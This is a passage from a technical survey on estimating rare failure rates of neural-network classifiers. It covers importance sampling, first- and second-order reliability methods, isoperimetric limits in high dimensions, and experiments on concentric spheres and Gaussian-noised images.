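Certified distances give an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate itself by sampling requires some failures, and importance sampling produces more of them by drawing inputs from another distribution, the proposal. Let π be the density of the input distribution and q the density of the proposal. Each draw x that fails scores its weight, w(x) = π(x)/q(x), and each draw that passes scores zero. The average score estimates the failure rate, because

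∫_E w(x) q(x) dx = ∫_E π(x) dx = μ(E).

This holds if the proposal gives positive probability to every part of E that has positive probability under π. The relative error after N draws is then √((M/μ² − 1)/N), where M is the second moment of the scores (the average squared score).

The ideal proposal is the input distribution restricted to E. Every draw from it fails and scores exactly μ, so a single draw gives the failure rate. But computing that score requires knowing μ, so practical methods use a proposal that is close to the ideal and has a known density.

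An obvious candidate is a wider Gaussian. If the inputs follow N(0, I), a proposal of N(0, s²I) with s above 1 reaches distant failures more often. UBC's *Monte Carlo methods*, a set of lecture slides, shows that this fails in high dimensions. In each coordinate the average squared weight is s²/√(2s² − 1). The coordinates are independent, so these averages multiply, and the second moment of the weights is

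(s²/√(2s² − 1))ⁿ.

For s = 1.1 the number in brackets is only 1.0154, but its nth power is about 2,000 in 500 dimensions and more than 10²⁰ in 3,072. (The slides make the variance 1.8 × 10⁴ for s = 1.2 in 100 dimensions. Their own formula gives 133, and the larger figure seems to come from omitting the square root.)

The thin shells explain this growth. In 3,072 dimensions, draws from N(0, I) lie about 55.4 from the center, give or take 0.7, while draws from the wider proposal lie about 61 from it, so the proposal almost never produces an input as short as a typical draw from N(0, I). A typical weight is about 10⁻¹³, but the average weight is 1 because it depends on enormous weights that a sample of practical size will almost never contain.

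If the failure set is a half-space whose edge is a distance a from the center, only one direction matters, and a better proposal changes the Gaussian only along that direction. The design point is the failure nearest the center, which is also the most probable failure. Shifting the whole Gaussian to center it there makes half of all draws fail. Each draw's weight is then e^(−ax₁ + a²/2), where x₁ is the coordinate toward the design point. The other coordinates cancel, so they add nothing to the variance, however many there are. The second moment of the scores is e^(a²)Φ(−2a).

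The table compares the three proposals for a half-space with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in 784 dimensions.

| Proposal | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Input distribution (direct sampling) | 10⁸ |
| Gaussian widened by 10% in every direction | 2 × 10¹² |
| Gaussian shifted to the design point | 540 |

In one dimension, widening the sampling distribution by 10% would require about an eighth as many draws as direct sampling. Each additional dimension multiplies the required number by 1.0154, so by about 130 dimensions widening no longer saves any draws.

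The shift works well because there is only one design point and the proposal is centered on it. If E consists of two opposite half-spaces with equal probability and the proposal is centered on the edge of one, a draw has less than one chance in 10²² of landing in the other. The estimate is then half the true rate, and nothing in the sample indicates an error.

### Approximations at the design point

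Structural engineers often estimate the failure rate without sampling, using the geometry around the design point. They transform the inputs into standard Gaussian variables and find the design point's distance β from the center. The first-order reliability method treats the failure set as a half-space whose boundary is β from the center, which gives a failure rate of Φ(−β). Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, calls this method and its second-order refinement perhaps the most important results behind modern engineering design codes. According to Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, first-order methods remain the most popular when the system's response is close to linear.

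The formula Φ(−β) resembles the limit Φ(−r/σ), but β is measured from the center, while r is the median distance from random inputs. The formula gives an estimate, which can be too high or too low. In the earlier example, where a model fails on every point more than 29.6 from the center in 784 dimensions, Φ(−β) is about 10⁻¹⁹², while the true failure rate is 1%.

Finding the design point also requires a search, which has the weakness already described. Vořechovský notes that the usual algorithms rely on the limit state function decreasing toward the design point, and that they can get stuck in a local minimum. If the search stops at a failure 5.5 from the center when the nearest is at 4.75, the first-order estimate is about 50 times too low. A pass-or-fail test gives these algorithms no slope to follow.

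The second-order method also uses the curvature of the failure set's boundary at the design point. A boundary that bends away from the center leaves fewer failures than a half-space would, and one that bends toward the center leaves more. The boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures κᵢ, counted as positive when it bends away. The estimate is

μ ≈ e^(−β²/2) / (β√(2π) · √∏(1 + βκᵢ)).

The first part, e^(−β²/2)/(β√(2π)), is close to Φ(−β) when β is large, and the product corrects for curvature.

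Both methods assume that the boundary near the design point is representative of the region where failures occur. Vořechovský cites a result by Breitung and Hohenbichler that a small neighborhood of the design point contains most of the failure probability. But in high dimensions, most of the failure probability can lie far from the design point, even when the failure set is a half-space. For a half-space with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in 784 dimensions, the design point is 4.75 from the center, but a typical failure is about 28 from the design point, because failure restricts only the coordinate in the direction of the design point and the other 783 vary as they do for any input.

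This distance doesn't matter for a half-space, because its boundary is flat, but it does matter when the boundary curves. Suppose the model fails when an input's component toward the design point exceeds 4.75 + v²/200, where v is the input's distance perpendicular to that direction. At v = 1, this threshold is only 0.005 higher than at the design point, but at v = 28, near which most of the probability lies, it is 3.9 higher. The table gives the failure rates for this boundary, a flat one, and one that curves the other way.

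| Boundary in 784 dimensions | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Bends away from the center | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Bends toward the center | 10⁻⁶ | 198 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the first-order method estimates a failure rate of one in a million for a model that fails on a fifth of its inputs, and the second-order method gives a number that is not a valid probability. Nothing about the design point suggests a problem, since it is the only nearest failure and the boundary there is almost flat. In 20 dimensions, the same curvature would change the failure rate by less than a factor of two.

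Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, found that methods which work well in low dimensions can become impractical in high ones, though some kinds of random simulation still work. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* concludes that the first-order method may nonetheless work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems. However, the method gives no indication of how accurate its answer is.

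### How rare a failure must be

Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Rare Events in High Dimensions*, prove that under smoothness conditions the relative error of the second-order formula is at most of order d²/λ, so the formula is reliable when d² is much smaller than λ. Here d = n − 1 is the number of directions along the boundary, and λ measures how extreme the failures are. For a standard Gaussian, λ = β². The boundary's shape is assumed to grow in proportion to β, so that its radius of curvature stays comparable to its distance from the center.

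An example in their paper shows that no general guarantee can have a weaker condition than this one. In the example, the model fails when the component toward the design point exceeds √λ + v²/(2√λ), and the relative error lies between two fixed multiples of d²/λ whenever d²/λ is small enough.

At a height h above the design point, the exponent of the Gaussian density contains −(√λ + h)²/2, which expands to −λ/2 − h√λ − h²/2. The second-order formula is inaccurate because it keeps the first two terms and drops the last. In this example, the curvature limits v² to about d/2 for typical failures, which puts the boundary at a height of about d/(4√λ). The formula therefore omits a factor of roughly e^(−d²/(32λ)), which is close to 1 only when d² is small compared with λ. This omission accounts for most of the thousandfold error in the table's second row.

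In another of their examples, the boundary has no curvature at the design point and rises with the fourth power of v. The second-order estimate is then the same in every dimension, but its accuracy still depends on dimension. The first correction, as a fraction of the estimate, is −(d² + 2d + 24)/(24λ), so the estimate fails when d² is comparable to λ.

Failure rates of practical interest are far from meeting this condition. A half-space with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ has λ = 22.6, so d would have to be well below 5. In 784 dimensions, λ would have to be far greater than 613,000, and a half-space with λ = 613,000 already has a failure rate of about 10⁻¹³³⁰⁰⁰.

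The condition is weaker for flatter boundaries, because the error bound multiplies d²/λ by terms that depend on the boundary's curvature and higher derivatives, and these terms can be small. If the curvature in the first example is divided by d, the bound falls to order 1/λ, regardless of the dimension. Katsevich and Katsevich prove this only when d is small compared with λ, a restriction they suspect is unnecessary. For a neural network, then, the method's accuracy depends on how flat the failure boundary is, both at the design point and across the region where failures typically occur.

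### Sampling when the formula is inaccurate

*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) presents GeoIS, a sampling method for cases where d² is not small compared with λ. GeoIS uses the second-order approximation as its proposal distribution and weights the samples to correct the approximation's errors.

Shifting a Gaussian to the design point is not enough when the boundary curves in many directions. In Katsevich and Katsevich's first example, when λ is large, the failures have half the variance of the original inputs in each direction along the boundary. The shifted Gaussian keeps the full variance, and this mismatch multiplies the second moment of the scores by 2/√3, or about 1.15, per direction. Over 100 directions, the second moment grows by a factor of 1.8 million, through the same compounding that makes the widened Gaussian fail.

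GeoIS matches the proposal's spread to the curvature. For each draw, it picks a position along the boundary from a Gaussian with the corrected variances and finds the height of the approximate boundary there. It then moves a random distance from that height. The distance follows an exponential distribution because the density of failures falls off roughly exponentially with depth. With a fixed probability, such as one half, it moves into the failure set, and otherwise it moves away from it. It needs the draws that move away because the true boundary may lie below the approximate one, and a proposal that never sampled the gap would miss the failures there however many draws it made. The final estimate is the second-order estimate multiplied by an average correction factor.

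If the approximation were perfect and half of the draws went each way, the squared relative error would be 1/N, so 100 draws would give a relative error of 10%. Wang and colleagues bound how much worse the real error can be for a slightly modified estimator that agrees with GeoIS with high probability. For a failure set that grows in proportion to its distance from the center, a fixed number of draws is enough as long as d²/λ stays bounded, even if that ratio is too large for the second-order formula. For a set that keeps its size and only moves farther out, the guarantee needs d²/√λ to stay bounded, which is much stricter. In either case, if the ratio grows without limit, the number of draws the guarantee requires can grow exponentially with it.

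In four test problems, including a rare loss on a financial portfolio and a model of diffusion through a random material, GeoIS had a much smaller relative variance than competing methods. In high dimensions its variance was several orders of magnitude below that of a Gaussian shifted to the design point. A method that fits the proposal's full covariance to the sampled failures performed much worse as the dimension grew, because it had too many parameters to fit.

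GeoIS needs a single design point and the curvature of the boundary there, both computed before sampling starts. Its guarantee also requires λ to be at least 2n. For a half-space with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, that allows at most 11 dimensions. In 784 dimensions, the guarantee would require the design point to be at least 39.6 from the center, and a half-space at that distance has a probability of about 10⁻³⁴².

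## Experiments where the data are spherical or Gaussian by construction

Real data do not follow the distributions for which the isoperimetric theorems are exact. To compare the theorems with trained networks, researchers have created those distributions, either by placing all the data on spheres or by adding Gaussian noise to real images.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. A point's distance from the center determines its sphere, so a perfect classifier exists. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its failure rate on each sphere is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence.

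They then searched for errors from random starting points with projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step so that its correct label never changed. Without this restriction, the search could have left the inner sphere and crossed the boundary between the classes, which for an ideal classifier is only 0.15 away. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point.

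Random points on the sphere are much farther apart than that. The median distance between two of them is √2 times the radius (*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, 2018), or 1.41 here. Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 points, and the closest of the about 50 million pairs was 1.25 apart.

Two-dimensional slices through the space help explain how errors can be close yet rare. In a slice along two random directions, the network's decision boundary was almost a circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions that led to severe errors, the network misclassified the whole circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Random draws almost never land near such a circle, because two directions out of 500 account for very little of a typical point's length.

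In 10 to 90 dimensions, tested in steps of 10, the search found no errors at some stage of training, though it may have missed some. In 100 dimensions it kept finding errors, at an average distance of about 0.7. For a fixed failure rate, the theorem's limit on this distance shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, which would reduce 0.7 in 100 dimensions to 0.31 in 500. The observed distance of 0.18 in 500 dimensions suggests that the network there also fails more often, or that its failure set is less compact.

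Some failures on concentric spheres are specific to this kind of data. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) studied networks that classify new points well but misclassify every training point when it is moved radially to the other sphere. In infinitely wide networks, this move multiplies the output by the ratio of the radii and adds a correction that depends on the output bias, a constant in the last layer. With a small bias, the output keeps its sign, so the predicted label doesn't change when it should. A larger bias solved the problem. They attribute the failure to the dataset and the architecture, and doubt that it matters for realistic data, where a point's direction carries information. The moved training points are finite in number, so they contribute nothing to the failure rate.

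### From the distance to a failure rate

Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks to see how close they came to the theorem's limit. They used three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and five training set sizes, with four networks for each combination. At several points during training, they estimated each network's failure rate from a million random draws and its average distance to an error from 100 searches. The distances were always close to the limit for the measured failure rate, despite large differences in architecture. A few were slightly beyond it, which must be due to measurement error because exact values cannot pass the limit.

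This comparison covers only failure rates that a million draws can measure. Networks trained on 10,000 or more examples eventually became too accurate to include. The first network, with no errors in 10 million draws per sphere, gives some idea of what happens at lower rates. On the inner sphere, the average distance is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Setting the distance to 0.18 and solving for μ gives

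μ ≤ Φ(−0.18 × √500) = Φ(−4.02) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵.

A failure rate that high would have produced nearly 300 errors in 10 million draws, but there were none. The theorem still holds because it gives only an upper limit, though that limit is at least about 100 times too high as an estimate of the failure rate.

Measured by distance, the network is much closer to the limit. A cap with a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would be 0.22 from a typical point, and the network's errors were 0.18 away. But a small difference in distance corresponds to a large difference in probability, and this effect grows as failures become rarer. The table shows the cap formula's estimates when failures are slightly closer than a cap would be.

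| True failure rate | Estimate if failures are 10% closer | Estimate if failures are 20% closer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The distances in a plot could therefore match the theorem very closely even if the implied failure rates were wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### Calculating the failure rate from a network's weights

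One of the three architectures is simple enough to analyze without sampling. The quadratic network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, squares each of the resulting values, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the outer sphere when

Σ αᵢzᵢ² > 1,

where the 500 coefficients αᵢ depend only on the network's parameters. The boundary is an ellipsoid. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If α₁ is 1.2, for example, the network misclassifies the point of the inner sphere at the end of the first axis.

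To find the failure rate on the inner sphere, write a random point as a standard Gaussian point u divided by its length. The network fails when Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This sum has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². Because it has 500 independent terms, Gilmer and colleagues treat it as Gaussian, which gives

μ ≈ Φ(m/s).

This is the formula from their appendix. The version in their main text is missing a minus sign and a square.

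A network can have a tiny failure rate even if all its coefficients are wrong. If half of them are 0.4 and half are 1.2, for example, then m = −100 and s = 14.1, and the formula gives a failure rate of 8 × 10⁻¹³. The rate is so low because a typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the errors cancel and the sum stays close to the average coefficient, 0.8. The formula is inaccurate this far into the tail, and an exact calculation gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 60,000 times lower.

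With an unlimited supply of training data, the quadratic network learned a perfect solution. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million draws from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. Gilmer and colleagues report two inconsistent sets of figures for this network. The text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated failure rate of 10⁻²⁰, while the histogram caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. Both rates are rough because they come from the Gaussian approximation, and even the higher one is far too low to confirm by random testing.

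Ordinary training does little to remove such rare errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell but its worst errors grew, and within about 1,000 steps it began to fail on some inputs. Training minimizes the average loss, and extremely rare failures add almost nothing to it.

A network can also have a negligible failure rate even when it is too small to classify every point correctly. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has at least 1,000 independent input directions that don't affect its output, so it misclassifies any point of the outer sphere that lies in the subspace they span. Its estimated failure rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

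### Gaussian noise around real images

Ford and colleagues tested whether the failure sets of trained networks resemble half-spaces. They added noise to real images so that the distribution around each one was Gaussian. For each image, they found the noise standard deviation σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. If the failure set is a half-space, the nearest error is 2.33σ from the clean image.

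They tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Most images were close to the half-space prediction. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training (training on images altered to cause errors). Its errors were farther from the clean images than predicted, so the half-space formula would underestimate its failure rate in noise. This is consistent with the isoperimetric theorem, which does not cover the clean image.

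The theorem applies to the noisy copies themselves. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 copies of each image, searched for an error near each copy, and compared the median distance to these errors with the theorem's limit. The median was close to the limit for all five networks.

The agreement is much looser for individual images. At σ = 0.08, 0.1% of noisy copies of the panda photograph mentioned earlier received the label "miniature poodle", and a search found that label at a distance of 0.189. The half-space formula gives a rate of 0.9% for this distance, nine times the measured rate. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of copies at σ = 0.04 received the label "frog", and the search found an error at a distance of 0.159. The formula gives 0.0035%, one-sixtieth of the measured rate. (Ford and colleagues print a predicted distance of 0.081 for this image, but their formula gives 0.115.) These failure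 rates are high enough to measure with a few thousand draws, and the formula's errors would probably be larger for rarer failures.

The theorem is more useful for checking the results of a search. Several published defenses disabled the search by removing the gradient it follows, which made errors seem farther from images without moving them. Ford and colleagues found that none of these defenses made networks more accurate in Gaussian noise. By the theorem, if a network misclassifies 10% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.13 of an error, even if a search finds none.

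A network can perform poorly in noise even when clean images are far from any error. Ford and colleagues found this in an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network withstood small changes to clean images but correctly classified only 78% of images with noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. They suggest that it had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones.

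### Later tests of the flat-boundary formula

Later work tests the half-space picture on other networks and with other methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) used this picture to estimate failure rates under Gaussian noise in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. Their method replaces the boundary between the predicted label and each other label with a flat one, computed from the network's outputs and their gradients. It then calculates the probability that noise crosses at least one of these boundaries, without counting overlaps twice. A second version first averages the outputs and gradients over a few noisy copies of the input.

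For image networks including ResNet18, the estimates agreed well with direct sampling when σ was small and became less accurate as it grew. Han and colleagues used 10,000 draws per image as their reference, which is too few to measure failure rates far below 10⁻⁴. They also measured accuracy on the probability of keeping the original label, which would be wrong by only 0.1% if the true failure rate were 10⁻⁶ and the estimate were 10⁻³. Their results therefore support the formula for common failures but give little evidence of its accuracy for rare ones.

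Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared the errors found by a search with the effect of random noise. For one ImageNet network, the search found a small change that caused an error for 94% of images. They applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images, each up to ten times as large as the change the search had found. At least one random change caused an error for only 2.5% of these images.

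This fits the half-space picture qualitatively, since random steps rarely point toward a flat boundary, but failures were far more common than that picture predicts. On CIFAR-10, a random step ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of crossing it. At that rate, 2,000 steps per image would cause an error on about one image in 33,000. In a typical two-class CIFAR-10 problem, they caused errors on 41% of images. The average failure rate under this noise was therefore at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than 10,000 times the prediction. Boundaries that curve toward the image could explain the gap, but so could a search that overestimated the distance to the nearest error by about 60%.

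Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured the curvature of decision boundaries in CIFAR-10 networks. Every boundary point they examined curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. For ordinary networks, the average curvature tended to be away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the image.

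In high dimensions, even a slight curve in the boundary can change the failure rate substantially. If a flat boundary lies 0.233 from an image and the noise has σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, the failure rate is 1%. If the boundary instead curves away from the image with an average curvature of 0.01 (a radius of 100), typical noise has to go another 0.15 to cross it, and the failure rate falls to about 0.006%.

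Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training usually increases the number of different labels close to an image, which may help explain the deviation in Ford and colleagues' experiment. Suppose nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong label, surround an image at equal distances and at right angles to each other. For a total failure rate of 1%, each boundary must be about 3.06σ away, while a single boundary would be 2.33σ away. The half-space formula can therefore give too low a failure rate even when every boundary is flat.

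Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain why errors lie close to real images without using a failure rate. They sampled inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these inputs varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class varied in about 10. A region that extends in almost every direction is likely to come close to any image. Across 18 networks, the fewer dimensions these regions had, the farther images were from them. But as with the thin slabs described earlier, this closeness does not determine how often the network fails.

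### Where the isotropy comes from

In both kinds of experiment, the researchers chose an isotropic input distribution, meaning one that varies equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues chose data with this property. Ford and colleagues used real images but sampled Gaussian noise around one image at a time, so their failure rate is the share of that image's noisy copies that the network gets wrong. It is not the network's failure rate on new photographs, which depends on how real images vary.

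*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers anisotropic as well as isotropic noise. For a flat boundary, the amount of noise needed to cause errors depends on how much the noise varies in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If that direction is typical, noise with a given total variance has about the same effect however the variance is distributed among the pixels. To cause errors, the noise must then be roughly √n times as long as the distance to the boundary, where n is the number of pixels.

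Franceschi and colleagues tested this on 30,000 ImageNet images by adding noise only to nearly white pixels, with the same total variance for every image. For most images, the length of noise needed to change the label in 15% of noisy copies was between ½√n and 2√n times the distance to the nearest error, as predicted. Some images with many white pixels needed more noise. They suggest that this is because white pixels are often in the background, which makes the direction of the boundary atypical with respect to the noise.

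## Why unequal variance and localized data weaken the theorems

The exact limits on distance assume that inputs vary equally in every direction, but real inputs usually do not. For example, the pixels of a photograph brighten and darken together, so photographs differ much more in overall brightness than in fine texture. For Gaussian inputs, unequal variance changes the limit in a simple way, but other departures from the assumptions can remove it.

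### The inequality for unequal variances

Let the inputs follow N(θ, Σ), a Gaussian distribution with mean θ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that for every failure set E and every ε,

μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε/‖Σ^½‖).

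Here Σ^½ is the square root of Σ, the matrix that turns a standard Gaussian draw into a draw from N(0, Σ), and ‖Σ^½‖ is the largest factor by which this matrix stretches any vector. Under straight-line distance, that factor is σ₁, the standard deviation of the inputs in the direction in which they vary most. Setting the right-hand side to one half gives

median distance to E ≤ −σ₁Φ⁻¹(μ), for any failure rate μ below one half.

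The proof shifts and rescales the space so that the inputs become standard Gaussian. This maps E to a set A with the same probability, and the ordinary Gaussian inequality applies to A. Reversing the rescaling stretches distances by a factor of at most σ₁, so every point within ε/σ₁ of A maps back to a point within ε of E. The ε-expansion of E is therefore at least as probable as the (ε/σ₁)-expansion of A.

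Prescott and colleagues also show that the inequality becomes an equality for a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. The limit therefore cannot be lowered for Gaussian inputs, even if they hardly vary in the other directions.

### One long direction

Suppose inputs have 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 in one of them and 0.1 in each of the rest. If a model fails on a half-space with probability 10⁻³, the edge of that half-space is 3.09 standard deviations from the center. That distance is 30.9 if the half-space faces the direction with the large standard deviation, and 0.31 if it faces one of the others. Two models with the same failure rate can therefore differ a hundredfold in how far their failures lie from a typical input, even though both failure sets are half-spaces.

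An isotropic Gaussian with the same total variance, 109.99, has σ = 0.33 and gives a limit of about 1.0. That limit is far too low for one half-space and more than three times the correct value for the other. The table shows the failure rate a tester would infer from the median distance r using Φ(−r/σ), with the correct value, σ₁ = 10, and with the isotropic value, σ = 0.33.

| Failure set, with a true rate of 10⁻³ | Median distance | Limit on the rate with σ₁ = 10 | Limit on the rate with σ = 0.33 |
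|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space facing the long direction | 30.9 | 10⁻³ | below 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ |
| Half-space facing a short direction | 0.31 | 49% | 18% |

With the correct value, the limit is always valid but nearly useless for the second half-space. To show a failure rate of 10⁻³, the tester would have to certify a median distance of 30.9, about three times the typical length of an input. The isotropic value is more dangerous because it can produce an extremely low limit for a model that fails once in a thousand inputs.

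### Effective dimension

The effective dimension of a distribution is its total variance divided by its largest variance in any direction. It equals the number of dimensions only if the variance is the same in every direction. In the example it is 109.99/100, or about 1.1.

For Gaussian inputs, the effective dimension d determines how far away failures can be relative to the size of the inputs. The root-mean-square distance of an input from the center is σ₁√d, the square root of the total variance. Dividing the limit on the median distance by σ₁√d gives −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d.

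| Effective dimension | Limit as a share of typical length, failure rate 10⁻³ | Limit as a share of typical length, failure rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 295% | 453% |
| 10 | 98% | 150% |
| 100 | 31% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 15% |

The thickness of the shell also depends on effective dimension. For a Gaussian, the squared length has a standard deviation of √(2Tr(Σ²)), where Tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. This is at most √(2/d) times the average squared length, where d is the effective dimension. In the example, the squared length averages 110 with a standard deviation of 141, and 90% of inputs have lengths between 3.2 and 19.9. If the same total variance were spread evenly across all directions, 90% would have lengths between 10.1 and 10.9.

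This supports Gilmer and colleagues' expectation of a similar limit for Gaussians that vary widely in enough directions. If 100 of the 1,000 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have 0.1, the effective dimension is 109. At a failure rate of 10⁻³, a typical input then has a failure within 30% of its length. To keep the limit below half the typical length, the effective dimension must be at least 39 for a failure rate of 10⁻³, 91 for 10⁻⁶ and 144 for 10⁻⁹.

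This problem does not affect Ford and colleagues' noisy photographs, because the added noise was isotropic. Even at an effective dimension of 1.1, a model that fails along a direction in which the data vary little has failures close to typical inputs, but this is due to the model, not the geometry of the data.

### Rescaling to equal variance

A tester who knows Σ can remove the unequal variance by measuring each direction in its own standard deviations, as structural engineers do. The failure rate stays the same because the same inputs fail. In the example, both half-spaces are then 3.09 from the center, inputs again lie in a thin shell about 31.6 from the center, and the isotropic theorem applies exactly.

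After rescaling, however, one unit of distance is 10 original units along the long direction and 0.1 along a short one. An attacker who can move an input by 0.5 original units can reach the half-space that faces a short direction, which is 0.31 units away, but covers less than 2% of the distance to the half-space that faces the long direction. The two half-spaces are equally far away in rescaled units, so rescaled distance does not show which model is easier to attack.

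This doesn't matter for estimating a failure rate, provided that the tester can certify rescaled distances. Converting an ordinary certified distance isn't enough, because a ball of radius r in the original space guarantees a rescaled distance of only r/σ₁, which leads back to the weak limit. She has to certify an ellipsoid around each input that is a hundred times as long in the long direction as in the others. Randomized smoothing can do this if its noise has the same shape as the data. For example, noise drawn from N(0, 4Σ) is twice as wide as the data in every direction. Isotropic noise that is twice as wide as the data in the long direction would have a standard deviation of 20, which is 200 times the data's standard deviation in every other direction.

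Rescaling also requires a good estimate of Σ. A 96×96-pixel color image has 27,648 dimensions, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that estimating a full-rank covariance matrix takes at least that many images. The classes in their datasets had between 300 and about 4,400 images each. With too few images, the estimated variance is zero in many directions, and those directions cannot be rescaled.

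Many non-Gaussian distributions can be rescaled in the same way. A distribution is log-concave if its density has the form e^(−V) for a convex function V. Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex shapes, such as cubes and balls, are log-concave. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) proves that concentration in every log-concave distribution depends only on the largest variance, up to a constant factor that is the same in all dimensions. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured this in 1995. According to the paper, ChatGPT found most of the ideas and proofs. An older bound used the diameter of the convex shape, which is much worse in high dimensions because it depends on the most extreme points.

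To apply this to failures, let f(x) be the distance from an input x to E. Moving x changes f by at most the distance moved. Any such function differs from its average by at least tσ₁ with probability at most 2e^(−ct), where c is a universal constant. Since f is 0 on E, the average distance to E is at most σ₁ ln(2/μ)/c.

This limit grows as log(1/μ), while the Gaussian limit grows only as √(log(1/μ)). The faster growth is unavoidable because some log-concave distributions have longer tails than a Gaussian. For example, if a model fails when a single exponentially distributed input falls in the top millionth of its distribution, the median distance to a failure is 13.1 standard deviations, compared with 4.75 for a Gaussian input. The proof gives no value for c, so a tester cannot use this limit to calculate a failure rate.

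The thin-shell property also still holds when the effective dimension is large. Bizeul and colleagues cite a bound of 8Tr(Σ²) on the variance of the squared length of any mean-zero log-concave vector, four times the value for a Gaussian with the same covariance, so the squared length still concentrates around its mean.

### What rescaling cannot repair

Log-concave distributions have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. Bizeul and colleagues give an equivalent form of the 1995 conjecture: any surface that divides an isotropic convex body in two has area at least a constant times the volume of the smaller part. Data in separate clusters lack this property, because a surface through the gap between two clusters can divide the probability while passing through almost none of it.

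Suppose 99.9% of inputs come from a standard Gaussian and 0.1% from a second one, centered 100 units away. The model fails on every input more than 90 units from the main cluster's center in the direction of the small cluster, so its failure rate is 10⁻³. The small cluster raises the standard deviation in that direction to 3.3. After dividing distances in that direction by 3.3, a typical input is still 27 units from a failure, while the Gaussian limit for this failure rate is 3.09.

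This can mislead a tester who relies on certified distances. If she draws five inputs, there is a 99.5% chance that all come from the main cluster. A perfect certification method would show that each is about 27 rescaled units from the nearest failure, and the Gaussian formula would put the failure rate below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Random testing requires no assumption about the distribution's shape and would find a failure within 3,000 draws with 95% probability. She could apply the theorem to each cluster separately only if she knew that the small cluster existed.

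Heavy tails can have an even larger effect. Suppose inputs are drawn from a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.73 in every direction, but one input in a thousand is scaled up by a factor of 30. Each coordinate then has a variance of 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the distribution needs no rescaling. Ordinary inputs are about 23 from the center and the large ones about 688. If the model fails on every input more than 600 from the center, its failure rate is 10⁻³ and the median distance from an input to the nearest failure is 577.

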